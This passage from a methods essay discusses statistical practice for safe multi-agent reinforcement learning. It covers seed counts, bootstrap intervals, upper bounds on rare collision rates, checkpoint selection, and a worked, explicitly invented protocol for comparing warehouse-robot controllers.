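A small number of runs can also give similar results by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and an experimenter with only the three results could not have detected this.

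If a published table gives the standard deviation $s$ between runs, readers can calculate a rough confidence interval for the mean. For roughly normal scores from $S$ seeds, the half-width of the 95% interval is $t\,s/\sqrt{S}$, where $t$ comes from Student's distribution. This is $9.0\,s$ for two seeds, $2.5\,s$ for three, $1.2\,s$ for five and $0.7\,s$ for ten. A result of 90 ± 3 from three seeds therefore has an interval of about 83 to 97 if the 3 is a standard deviation, but 87 to 93 if it is already the half-width of a confidence interval, so a paper has to state which one it reports.

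Multi-agent papers have often left this out. In their 2022 review, Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty at all. Many also omitted the number of test episodes, and most used few training runs. Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, added 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022, and a fifth of the new papers did not state how they had averaged their results. The share without any measure of spread seems to have barely changed, from 33.8% to 31%. (The wording is ambiguous, but the earlier figure matches the third that Gorsane and colleagues found.)

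Those surveys are now dated, and they covered cooperative learning in general. The recent safe multi-agent papers report the spread of their results, but some still rely on very few runs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues used two seeds in their ten-agent test, Zhang and colleagues used three for Def-MARL, and Zheng and colleagues used six for SafeDiSTL.

### An accidental repetition

Tetteh and Fleming mainly investigated whether a vision–language model, a network that scores how well an image matches a description, could make the car safer. Their method adds a small reward bonus when the scene resembles descriptions of good driving. They later trained another set of policies to test a recalibrated bonus, but the recalibration never took effect in MetaDrive, so they had repeated their own experiment with identical settings. The table gives catastrophe rates, with the number of runs in brackets.

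| Setting (single-agent) | PPO-Lagrangian | With bonus, original runs | With bonus, repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% (3) | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) |
| Medium | 26.0% (5) | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) |
| Hard | 31.6% (10) | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) |

Repeating the runs with identical settings gave rates that differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. In the hard setting, the bonus appears to prevent 12.2 catastrophes per 100 episodes in the original runs but only 4.0 in the repeat. In the medium setting, the bonus looks slightly harmful in the original runs and slightly helpful in the repeat.

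These gaps could be due to chance. Tetteh and Fleming compared the two sets with permutation tests, in which between 29% and 54% of random regroupings of the runs produced a difference at least as large as the one observed.

They calculated a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points for the 12.2-point reduction in the hard setting by resampling whole training runs. Treating all 1,000 test episodes as independent would have given an interval of about 7 to 18 points, which is much too narrow. They consider the direction of the effect detectable but its size imprecise, which seems fair. The effect is probably smaller than the original runs suggest, because pooling all 15 runs with the bonus gives a reduction of 9.5 points.

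Four of the repeat runs in the hard setting used the same seed numbers as original runs, but their average rate still differed from that of the matching originals by 11.5 points. A seed number does not always fix all the randomness in a run, since GPU calculations can vary slightly between executions. Publishing the seed numbers is useful but does not replace repeating the training.

### Tools for a handful of runs

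The standard statistical tools for small numbers of runs come from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five single-agent algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples from these runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Results varied so much between samples that the published order of some algorithms was probably wrong.

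An invented example shows how the tools work. Two methods each train four times on two warehouse floors, and the entries are the joint safety rates of the resulting policies, in percent:

| Method | Narrow aisles | Open floor | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 70, 75, 80 | 70, 80, 85, 90 | 68.8 | 76.3 |
| B | 65, 70, 70, 75 | 70, 75, 75, 80 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

The *interquartile mean* pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. For method A, it drops 0, 70, 85 and 90 and averages 70, 75, 80 and 80. Scores must be on a common scale before pooling, as safety rates already are. Agarwal and colleagues recommend this average because a single outlier cannot dominate it as it can the mean, and because it varies less from sample to sample than the median.

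A *stratified bootstrap interval* shows how much the interquartile mean depends on the particular runs. To compute it, we draw four runs at random from each floor, allowing repeats, and recalculate the mean. The draws are "stratified" because each contains the original number of runs from each task. For method A, one draw might be 0, 70, 70 and 80 from the narrow aisles and 80, 85, 90 and 90 from the open floor, which gives an interquartile mean of 78.8. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

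The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on the same task, averaged over tasks. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each method per task, it is

$$P(X>Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w(x_{m,i},\,y_{m,j}),$$

where $w$ is 1 if $x$ is better, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Method A beats B with a probability of 59% in the narrow aisles and 75% on the open floor, or 67% overall. When Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to published claims on a set of video games called Procgen, several of the claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%.

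It is best to report the probability for each task as well as the average. In Tetteh and Fleming's original runs, the probability that a policy trained with the bonus was safer than one trained without it was 6% in the easy setting, 50% in the medium and 83% in the hard. A reader who saw only the average of 46% could conclude that the bonus makes no difference in any setting.

None of these tools makes up for having only three seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three, even though they could pool results from 26 games. In the easy MetaDrive setting, with three runs per method, the bootstrap interval for the increase in catastrophes was 5.3 to 35.3 points, which excludes zero. But there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even the most extreme result possible would occur by chance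 one time in 20.

### Averages that leave out the unsafe runs

In the warehouse example, method A has the higher interquartile mean and does better on probability of improvement, yet one of its eight runs produced a policy that violated a constraint in every test episode. Extreme runs like this may matter most for safety, even though discarding them makes sense for game scores, where one outlier can distort the average.

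This happens in practice too. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight single-agent methods with ten seeds each and tested every resulting policy in 1,000 episodes. In one task a simulated car had to stay in its lane, and in the other a drone had to fly a loop without crossing a ceiling. These are some of their results, as percentages of episodes without a violation:

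| Method and task (single-agent) | All episodes | Interquartile mean over seeds | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, drone | 70.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, drone | 58.6 | 64.3 | 0.0 |
| CPO, car | 64.2 | 73.7 | 0.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, car | 30.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| SAC with a large penalty, drone | 99.9 | 100 | 99.8 |

The drone figures for CPO are consistent with seven runs that were always safe and three that never were. The interquartile mean discards two of the three failures, so the method looks 13 points safer than it was. The interquartile mean can also make a method look less safe. The car figures for SAC-Lagrangian, which builds on the widely used off-policy method soft actor-critic (SAC), are consistent with three safe runs and seven unsafe ones, and there it discards two of the safe runs.

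If the pattern is right, CPO on the drone task gives a user a perfectly safe policy about 70% of the time and a useless one otherwise. Neither 70.0% nor 83.3% describes any policy the user would get. Someone who can test a policy before installing it may accept a 70% chance of a safe one, but someone who has to learn on the real drone would not.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the *performance profile*, a plot that keeps this information. For every score $\tau$, it shows the share of runs that scored above $\tau$. In the warehouse example, seven of A's eight runs have a joint safety rate above 50%, compared with all eight of B's. With ten runs or fewer, printing every run's safety rate is even simpler.

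The *worst-seed* rate is worth reporting alongside the average, but it is comparable only between methods with the same number of seeds. If one in ten training runs goes wrong, an experimenter has a 27% chance of seeing a bad run with three seeds and a 65% chance with ten. The more careful experimenter, who runs more seeds, will therefore usually report the lower worst-seed rate. The interquartile mean is still a good summary of return or completion time, as long as the safety figures include every run.

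### How many episodes a rare violation needs

If a policy violates a constraint with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

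| Episodes, all without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top two rows correspond to Def-MARL's drone flights through the corridor, nine with seven drones and 16 with three. All of them succeeded, but 16 successes in 16 flights are still compatible with a failure rate of one in six for the three-drone team. The 96 episodes correspond to Def-MARL's simulated tests, 32 for each of three seeds. Even with no violations, these tests could not have supported a claim that the violation rate is below 3%. A claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

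The limit rises to about $4.7/n$ after one violation and $6.3/n$ after two, so supporting the same 0.1% limit would take about 4,700 or 6,300 episodes, respectively.

Comparing two safe methods is even harder. An experimenter would need about 23,500 episodes of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between constraint violation rates of 0.1% and 0.2% of episodes. Near misses are more frequent, so comparing those first takes much less testing.

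Here $n$ must be the number of episodes, because records from agents in the same episode are not independent. A test of 96 episodes with three robots therefore has $n = 96$, although it contains 288 individual records.

**Clustering by seed.** The limit of $3/n$ applies to one fixed policy. It can be badly wrong for a claim about an algorithm, because episodes from the same training run resemble each other. Suppose one training run in ten produces a policy that collides in half of its episodes, and the other nine produce policies that never collide, so the average collision rate is 5%. An experimenter who trains three policies and tests each in 1,000 episodes has a 73% chance of getting only policies that never collide. The experimenter would then see 3,000 episodes without a collision and calculate an upper limit of 0.1%, which is one-fiftieth of the true average.

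A common correction divides the number of episodes by a factor that depends on how similar they are within a run. With $S$ runs of $E$ episodes each, the effective number of independent episodes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S\,E}{1+(E-1)\,\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between runs. For PPO-Lagrangian in the hard MetaDrive setting, $\rho$ comes to about 0.057, so the 500 test episodes were worth about 130 independent ones. With the same $\rho$, 3,000 episodes from ten runs would be worth about 165, and the limit after a clean record would be about 1.8% instead of 0.1%. No amount of further testing could raise the effective number above $S/\rho$, which is about 174. The value of $\rho$ for rare violations may be quite different, so these figures only indicate how large the loss can be.

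The formula for $p_{\max}$ also works with runs in place of episodes. If all three training runs of a method produce safe policies, up to 63% of its runs could still be unsafe. With ten safe runs, the limit is 26%.

Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, had no violations in any of its 10,000 test episodes in either task. With only ten seeds, these tests alone could not rule out that a quarter of training runs fail. Such a failure rate is unlikely because of a proof that the method's safety filter keeps any policy safe, however training turns out, provided that the model of the robot's motion is accurate. Ten seeds without violations would be much weaker evidence of safety for a method without such a guarantee.

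### Which checkpoint to test

A training run produces many checkpoints, and which one the experimenter tests can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

The *final checkpoint* is the simplest option. It is not chosen for its results, so its score has no selection bias. But training can end at a bad moment, for example just after a Lagrange multiplier has fallen and the cost has started to rise again.

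The *checkpoint with the highest return* is closer to what practitioners deploy, and Gorsane and colleagues recommend it in their protocol for cooperative learning. But their protocol does not consider safety, and selecting checkpoints by return can favour the least safe ones, much as selecting hyperparameters by reward does.

Picking the *safest checkpoint* has the opposite weakness, since a policy that has barely learned to move may have the fewest violations. A small number of episodes also can't identify the safest checkpoint. Gorsane and colleagues suggest testing the current policy in 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps, which gives 200 checkpoints in a run of 2 million steps. If all of them had a true joint safety rate of 95%, about 39 would still complete their 32 episodes without a violation. An author who picked one of these and reported the same 32 episodes would claim a joint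 safety rate of 100%.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much reporting the best score during training can distort a comparison. The published score for CURL, an Atari algorithm, was based on the maximum during training, while the score for an older algorithm, DER, came from the end of training. CURL appeared to be better. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER's score was far higher than CURL's published result.

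The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of episodes and report its results on another. For all eight methods, Yun and colleagues periodically tested each run in ten episodes and used these tests to select one checkpoint per seed. They then ran the selected checkpoint for 1,000 further episodes and reported only those results. Gorsane and colleagues likewise recommend retesting the selected policy in 320 episodes, ten times as many as before.

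Ten episodes are a small sample for choosing a checkpoint based on safety. A policy that violates a constraint in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of completing all ten without a violation. Choosing a poor checkpoint makes the method look worse than it could be, but the reported rate is still an unbiased estimate for the policy that Yun and colleagues selected, because it comes from separate episodes. Reporting the rate from the selection episodes would make the method look better than it is.

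The test episodes should also differ from those used in training. Tetteh and Fleming drew every MetaDrive test scenario from the pool the car had trained on, so they describe their results as performance under familiar conditions.

Costs recorded during training are no substitute for a separate test. In the hard MetaDrive setting, the average cost at the end of training was slightly higher with the bonus than without it (43.8 compared with 40.9), but in tests of the final policies it was much lower with the bonus (105.1 compared with 149.8). The car's actions and the traffic were random during training but not during testing.

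For safe methods, a sensible rule is to choose the checkpoint with the highest success rate among those that meet the safety requirement in the selection episodes. The rule, the number of candidate checkpoints and the number of selection episodes need to be the same for every method.

Picking the best of several seeds adds another selection step. For an ablation study, Yun and colleagues used the most accurate of their ten PS2-RL drone policies, which had a position error of 0.50 m, while the average over all ten was 0.61 m. This is reasonable for comparing variants of one policy, but a user should not expect an error of 0.50 m from a single training run. If a company planned to train ten policies and always install the best one, an experimenter would have to train several sets of ten to evaluate that procedure, since each set yields only one result.

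## A comparison protocol worked through from start to finish

Decisions about seeds, test episodes and checkpoints are easiest to defend if made before the first training run. Gorsane and colleagues published a set of defaults for these decisions in 2022. They wrote it for cooperative teams without safety constraints, so it needs additions before it can support a claim about collisions.

### The default protocol

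| Item | Default |
|---|---|
| Training | 2 million steps for off-policy methods, 20 million for on-policy methods |
| Independent training runs | 10 per method |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
| Final test | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found during training |
| Measures | Return, plus one measure specific to the environment, such as win rate |
| Results for each task | Mean return with a 95% confidence interval at every test |
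| Results over all tasks | Interquartile mean and optimality gap of normalised returns, with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals; probability of improvement; performance profiles |
| Reporting | All hyperparameters, code-level details and hardware; plots and tables; raw data and code |

The normalised return of a method with return $G$ on a task is

$$\frac{G-G_{\min}}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over all the methods in the comparison. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score. The protocol also requires the best published method of the same kind as a baseline, and the same computing budget for tuning every baseline.

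Most of these numbers come from common practice. The most common schedule was to test in 32 episodes every 10,000 steps, but only four of the 75 papers in the review used 32 episodes, and only four tested every 10,000 steps. Most papers did not report an interval.

Gorsane and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on Flatland, a railway simulator in which five trains had to reach their stations. They compared untuned versions of QMIX, VDN and independent learners over ten runs. The interquartile mean of the completion rate was 15.8% for QMIX (interval 1.9% to 30.4%) and 11.3% for VDN (interval 3.5% to 23.6%). They concluded that the data did not support any strong claim about which method was better.

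### Adoption since 2022

No later version of the protocol seems to have added safety, and adoption of the original has been partial. The follow-up survey by Singh and colleagues provides little evidence about adoption, because many of the papers it covers must have been finished before the protocol appeared in September 2022.

The protocol's software has been adopted more widely than its recommended settings, such as ten seeds per method. The Python package MARL-eval computes the protocol's statistics. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) introduced a training library that can save results in MARL-eval's format, and now does so by default, according to the documentation page *Reporting and plotting*. But the first BenchMARL benchmark used three seeds per method, and *MARLlib* (2022), another library, used four.

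*Efficient Commands*, the instructions for the SafePO safe-learning suite, sets training at 10 million steps for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, half the protocol's allowance for on-policy methods. The sample output on that page gives costs after a single evaluation episode. One single-agent method has a cost of 26.0 ± 19.5, which gives almost no indication of whether it meets a threshold of 25.

### What it lacks for safety

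The protocol has no cost measure and no threshold, so a team that crashes in every episode can rank first. It does not count violations during training, and it picks the best policy by return alone.

Normalisation can also distort a comparison, though less obviously. Joint safety rates of 99.0%, 99.4% and 99.8% become normalised scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do rates of 20%, 60% and 100%. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a single-agent benchmark that ranks algorithms on normalised reward and normalised violation, warns that normalising can also shrink large differences in violations and so favour methods with high reward. Safety rates, like the completion rate in the Flatland example, already run from 0 to 1 and should not be normalised.

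The test schedule also scales badly. Testing every 10,000 steps over 20 million training steps means 2,000 tests of 32 episodes each, or 64,000 episodes. At 400 steps per episode, testing takes 25.6 million steps, more than the training itself.

### An invented study: the claim, the measures and the threshold

In this invented study, eight round robots share a simulated floor. Each must carry a parcel to its own destination within 400 steps of 0.1 seconds. The experimenter compares three methods, all based on MAPPO: a fixed collision penalty, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and a safety filter that corrects the actions of a policy trained on task reward alone.

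The experimenter first writes down the claim to test, which is that one method's finished policies complete more deliveries than those of any other method that meets the safety requirement. To meet it, a method's finished policies must keep the whole team free of collisions in at least 95% of episodes. Every method receives equal tuning and 20 million training steps.

Because the claim concerns incidents, the primary safety measure is the *joint safety rate*. The primary task measure is the *success rate*, where success means all eight parcels arrive. The safe-success rate is a secondary measure, since ranking by it after applying a safety requirement would count safety twice. Each contact counts as one collision, and the episode continues after it.

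The required joint safety rate is 95% because the warehouse has enough staff to handle an interruption in one run out of twenty. A method meets the requirement if the whole 95% confidence interval for its rate is above 95%, and fails if the whole interval is below 95%. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

MAPPO-Lagrangian also needs a cost threshold for training, which here limits near misses. A robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it passes within 10 cm of another robot or a shelf. The experimenter may tune this training threshold but not the 95%.

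### Information and tuning

All three controllers use the same sensors, but the filter also uses equations of motion, so it belongs to the class "local with a model" while the other two are "local". The experimenter makes the simulated robots 10% heavier than the mass used in those equations so that the filter doesn't have a perfect model. Adding a fourth method, MAPPO-Lagrangian with the same filter, would let the experimenter measure how much of any lead comes from the filter, but it would require another 100 training runs.

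Each method gets 30 hyperparameter configurations, including its published one, and each configuration is run with three seeds. The network is fixed, and the search varies the learning rate, clipping limit and entropy coefficient for all three methods. It also varies the penalty weight for the first method; the multiplier's starting value, the multiplier's learning rate and the training threshold for MAPPO-Lagrangian; and two parameters of the filter.

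Thirty is a defensible number, though other studies have used far more:

- *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), a single-agent study, also gave each method 30 settings, but with 20 seeds per setting. Its new method had two more hyperparameters than the baseline it built on and still got only 30.
- *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates, tried 140 settings for most combinations of algorithm and task.
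- *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) tried 600 settings per task for its single-agent PPO baseline.

The best evidence on how many settings to try comes from *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026). They studied single agents that learn from stored data and consider 25 to 50 settings a practical compromise. Most of the gain in score came within that range on continuous-control tasks, but the ranking of the algorithms took more settings to stabilize. A search over 30 settings may therefore find a good policy for each method but still rank the methods incorrectly.

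Three tuning seeds are on the low side. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends at least five, so that the search does not pick a configuration that did well by luck.

### Selection, seeds and test episodes

The experimenter tests the last checkpoint of each tuning run in 200 episodes. A setting is eligible if its three runs average at most five unsafe episodes out of 200. The requirement allows ten, so the stricter limit leaves a margin of about two standard errors for a single policy. A policy with a true joint safety rate of exactly 95% would meet this limit only about 6% of the time. The experimenter then picks the eligible setting with the highest success rate, or the safest setting if none is eligible.

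The experimenter then trains each method ten times at its chosen setting, with fresh seeds. Tests of 32 episodes every 200,000 steps are enough for a learning curve. To choose a checkpoint, the experimenter runs each of the last ten checkpoints in 200 new episodes and applies the same rule. A simpler option is to always take the final policy, as in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025).

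That study also acknowledges that its tuning runs used different seeds from the final runs but the same evaluation episodes, a flaw that is easy to repeat. The robot study therefore needs separate lists of starting positions for tuning, choosing checkpoints and the final test.

In the final test, each of the ten policies runs from the same 1,000 starting positions. The default of 320 episodes would be too few to rule out rare collisions, since a policy with no collisions in 320 episodes could still have a true collision rate of 0.9%. Each policy also runs 1,000 episodes on a second floor with a different shelf arrangement, which is not used in training or selection.

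### Counting the computation

Tuning takes $3 \times 30 \times 3 = 270$ runs and the final comparison takes $3 \times 10 = 30$. At 20 million steps each, the 300 runs add up to 6 billion steps, 90% of them for tuning. The test episodes add less than 2% to this total.

Whether the study is feasible depends almost entirely on the simulator's speed. At 20,000 steps per second, 6 billion steps take three and a half days. In the Flatland example, a run of 2 million steps took about nine and a half hours on 20 processor cores and a GPU. At that speed, the study would take one such machine more than three years. Singh and colleagues also note that the recommended number of runs can require a lot of computation, and see simulators that run entirely on GPUs as the solution.

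Five tuning seeds instead of three would raise the total to 480 runs and 9.6 billion steps. A laboratory that cannot afford even 300 runs could cut the study to a quarter:

| | Full version | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Settings per method | 30 | 10 |
| Seeds per setting | 3 | 2 |
| Tuning runs | 270 | 60 |
| Final runs | 30 | 15 |
| Total runs | 300 | 75 |
| Training steps | 6 billion | 1.5 billion |

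The smaller version can still reveal a large difference, such as one method colliding in one of every ten episodes and another in one of every thousand. It can no longer support a claim about which method is best when well tuned, because ten settings are very few for a search over six hyperparameters. It also gives only a rough idea of how often training goes wrong. If all five final policies are safe, up to 45% of training runs could still produce unsafe ones, compared with 26% if all ten are safe in the full version. For the same spread between seeds, the confidence intervals are also about 1.7 times as wide.

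Trying fewer settings in order to keep all ten final seeds would be a mistake. Omi and colleagues found that results varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset. Extra seeds give a more precise estimate of how much one setting's results vary by chance, but they cannot show that a better setting exists.

Shorter training would also reduce the computation needed. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) trained MAPPO for about 2 million steps per run. At that length, the full design would need only 600 million steps, but we could only make claims about performance after 2 million steps, and that comparison favours methods that learn quickly.

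### The results table

All figures here are invented. Percentages are averages over ten final policies with 1,000 episodes each, and brackets give 95% intervals calculated over seeds.

| | Collision penalty | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information class | Local | Local | Local with a model |
| Joint safety rate | 88.9% (85.9–91.9) | 96.2% (92.3–100) | 99.6% (99.4–99.8) |
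| 95% requirement | Failed | Undecided | Met |
| Success rate | 89.8% (87.9–91.7) | 84.0% (80.9–87.1) | 77.8% (75.0–80.6) |
| Safe success | 80.5% | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Unsafe success | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| Safe failure | 8.4% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| Unsafe failure | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Joint safety rate of the worst seed | 81.5% | 80.9% | 99.1% |
| Near-miss cost of the worst robot (training threshold 2) | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
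| Collisions per episode | 0.13 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Encounters per episode | 22 | 18 | 9 |
| Joint safety rate on the unseen floor | 71% | 78% | 99.1% |
| Collisions per final training run | 61,000 | 48,000 | 900 |
| Collisions in all 90 tuning runs | 6.8 million | 5.4 million | 160,000 |

An encounter is any time two robots come within 50 cm of each other. This row follows *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026), which argues that counts of interference between agents should be divided by the number of opportunities for it.

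### Conclusions the table does and does not allow

The filter ranks first under the rule fixed in advance because it is the only method the study shows to meet the requirement. A warehouse that has equations of motion for its robots and needs 95% of runs to be free of collisions should choose the filter, but should expect more than a fifth of runs to end with parcels undelivered.

The collision penalty and MAPPO-Lagrangian use the same information, so the difference between their results reflects how they were trained. MAPPO-Lagrangian's joint safety rate is 7.3 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 3 to 12 points, but its delivery success rate is 5.8 points lower.

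The results do not establish that MAPPO-Lagrangian meets the 95% requirement, even though its joint safety rate averages 96.2%. Nine of its policies have rates between 97.4% and 98.4%, and the tenth has 80.9%. More training runs could settle whether it meets the requirement, but more test episodes would not. The near-miss row does not settle this either, because MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed within its training threshold of 2 and still had a collision in 3.8% of episodes.

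The table also doesn't support the claim that the filter is a better *learning* method. The filter had equations that the other methods lacked, and the study did not include the fourth method, which could have separated the two effects. On safe success, the three methods are within four points of each other, and the 0.9-point gap between the penalty and MAPPO-Lagrangian is far too small to show which is better.

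The claim that the filter makes the robots safe is also too strong. A rate of 99.6% means one unsafe episode in every 250, and since an episode lasts at most 40 seconds, that is more than one every three hours of driving. The filter has about 32 times fewer collisions per episode than the penalty but only about 13 times fewer per encounter, so some of its advantage comes from robots keeping out of each other's way. The experimenter should check individual seeds for this behavior. In Tetteh and Fleming's single-car results for the hardest setting, 28.6% of episodes with the bonus had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% without it. Most of these passive episodes came from two training seeds, and they may explain part of the apparent gain in safety.

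The results in the table do not justify training on real robots. Final runs with the filter averaged 900 collisions, and the search for its settings caused another 160,000.

Finally, the results cover eight robots on two floors. They do not show how the methods would perform with 20 robots or around people, and two floors are too few to rank the methods in general.

### The objection that a fixed protocol invites overfitting

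If every paper uses the same protocol, researchers will tune their methods to it, and scores may rise without the methods getting better. This has happened with the StarCraft benchmark. Gorsane and colleagues found that by 2021 the best published win rates were close to 100% on most of its 14 most popular maps. The benchmark's designers later discovered that agents could win by memorising time steps, because the battles were deterministic, and they released a second version to fix this.

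A policy that is safe on the map it was trained on may be unsafe on another. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* tested three safety rewards, with five training seeds for each combination of reward and map. Without a filter, every policy had collisions on a map it was not trained on.

Leaderboards add to the problem by ranking entries on differences that may be noise. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audited a benchmark in which learned agents defend a computer network. The top two entries were 4.65 points apart, but the confidence intervals for two published scores reproduced in the audit were about 20 points wide.

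The objection is strong against fixed *tasks* but weak against fixed *rules*, because without rules authors can fit the comparison to their own method, which is a worse problem. Omi and colleagues drew 8,000 random benchmarks of 10 to 20 tasks from their collection. For each of three algorithms, they found benchmarks of only 10 or 12 tasks that ranked it clearly first. An author who picks the tasks after seeing the results can favor an algorithm in the same way, as the StarCraft reanalysis showed.

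A sensible protocol fixes the measures, the tuning budget and the selection rule, and draws new floors for each study. The experimenter tunes on one set of floors and tests on others from the same generator. *GARDEN* (2026), which automatically designs rewards for cooperative teams, comes close to this. It developed each reward once, then trained ten matched seeds on every held-out scenario. It also discloses that its developers had looked at one of those scenarios in pilot runs, a kind of leak that a fixed rule makes visible.

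New floors make scores from different years harder to compare. A few permanent floors can provide continuity, as long as nobody bases the main claim on them.

The number of floors matters too. In the data of Omi and colleagues, the best method on a random benchmark of 10 to 15 tasks differed from the best on the full collection in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. With 25 tasks, it differed in about 10%. Tuning each method once and then training it afresh on 25 floors would require 750 final runs in the robot study in addition to the 270 for tuning, or about 20 billion steps. Few laboratories will fund that on their own, but several could divide the floors if they all followed the same rules.
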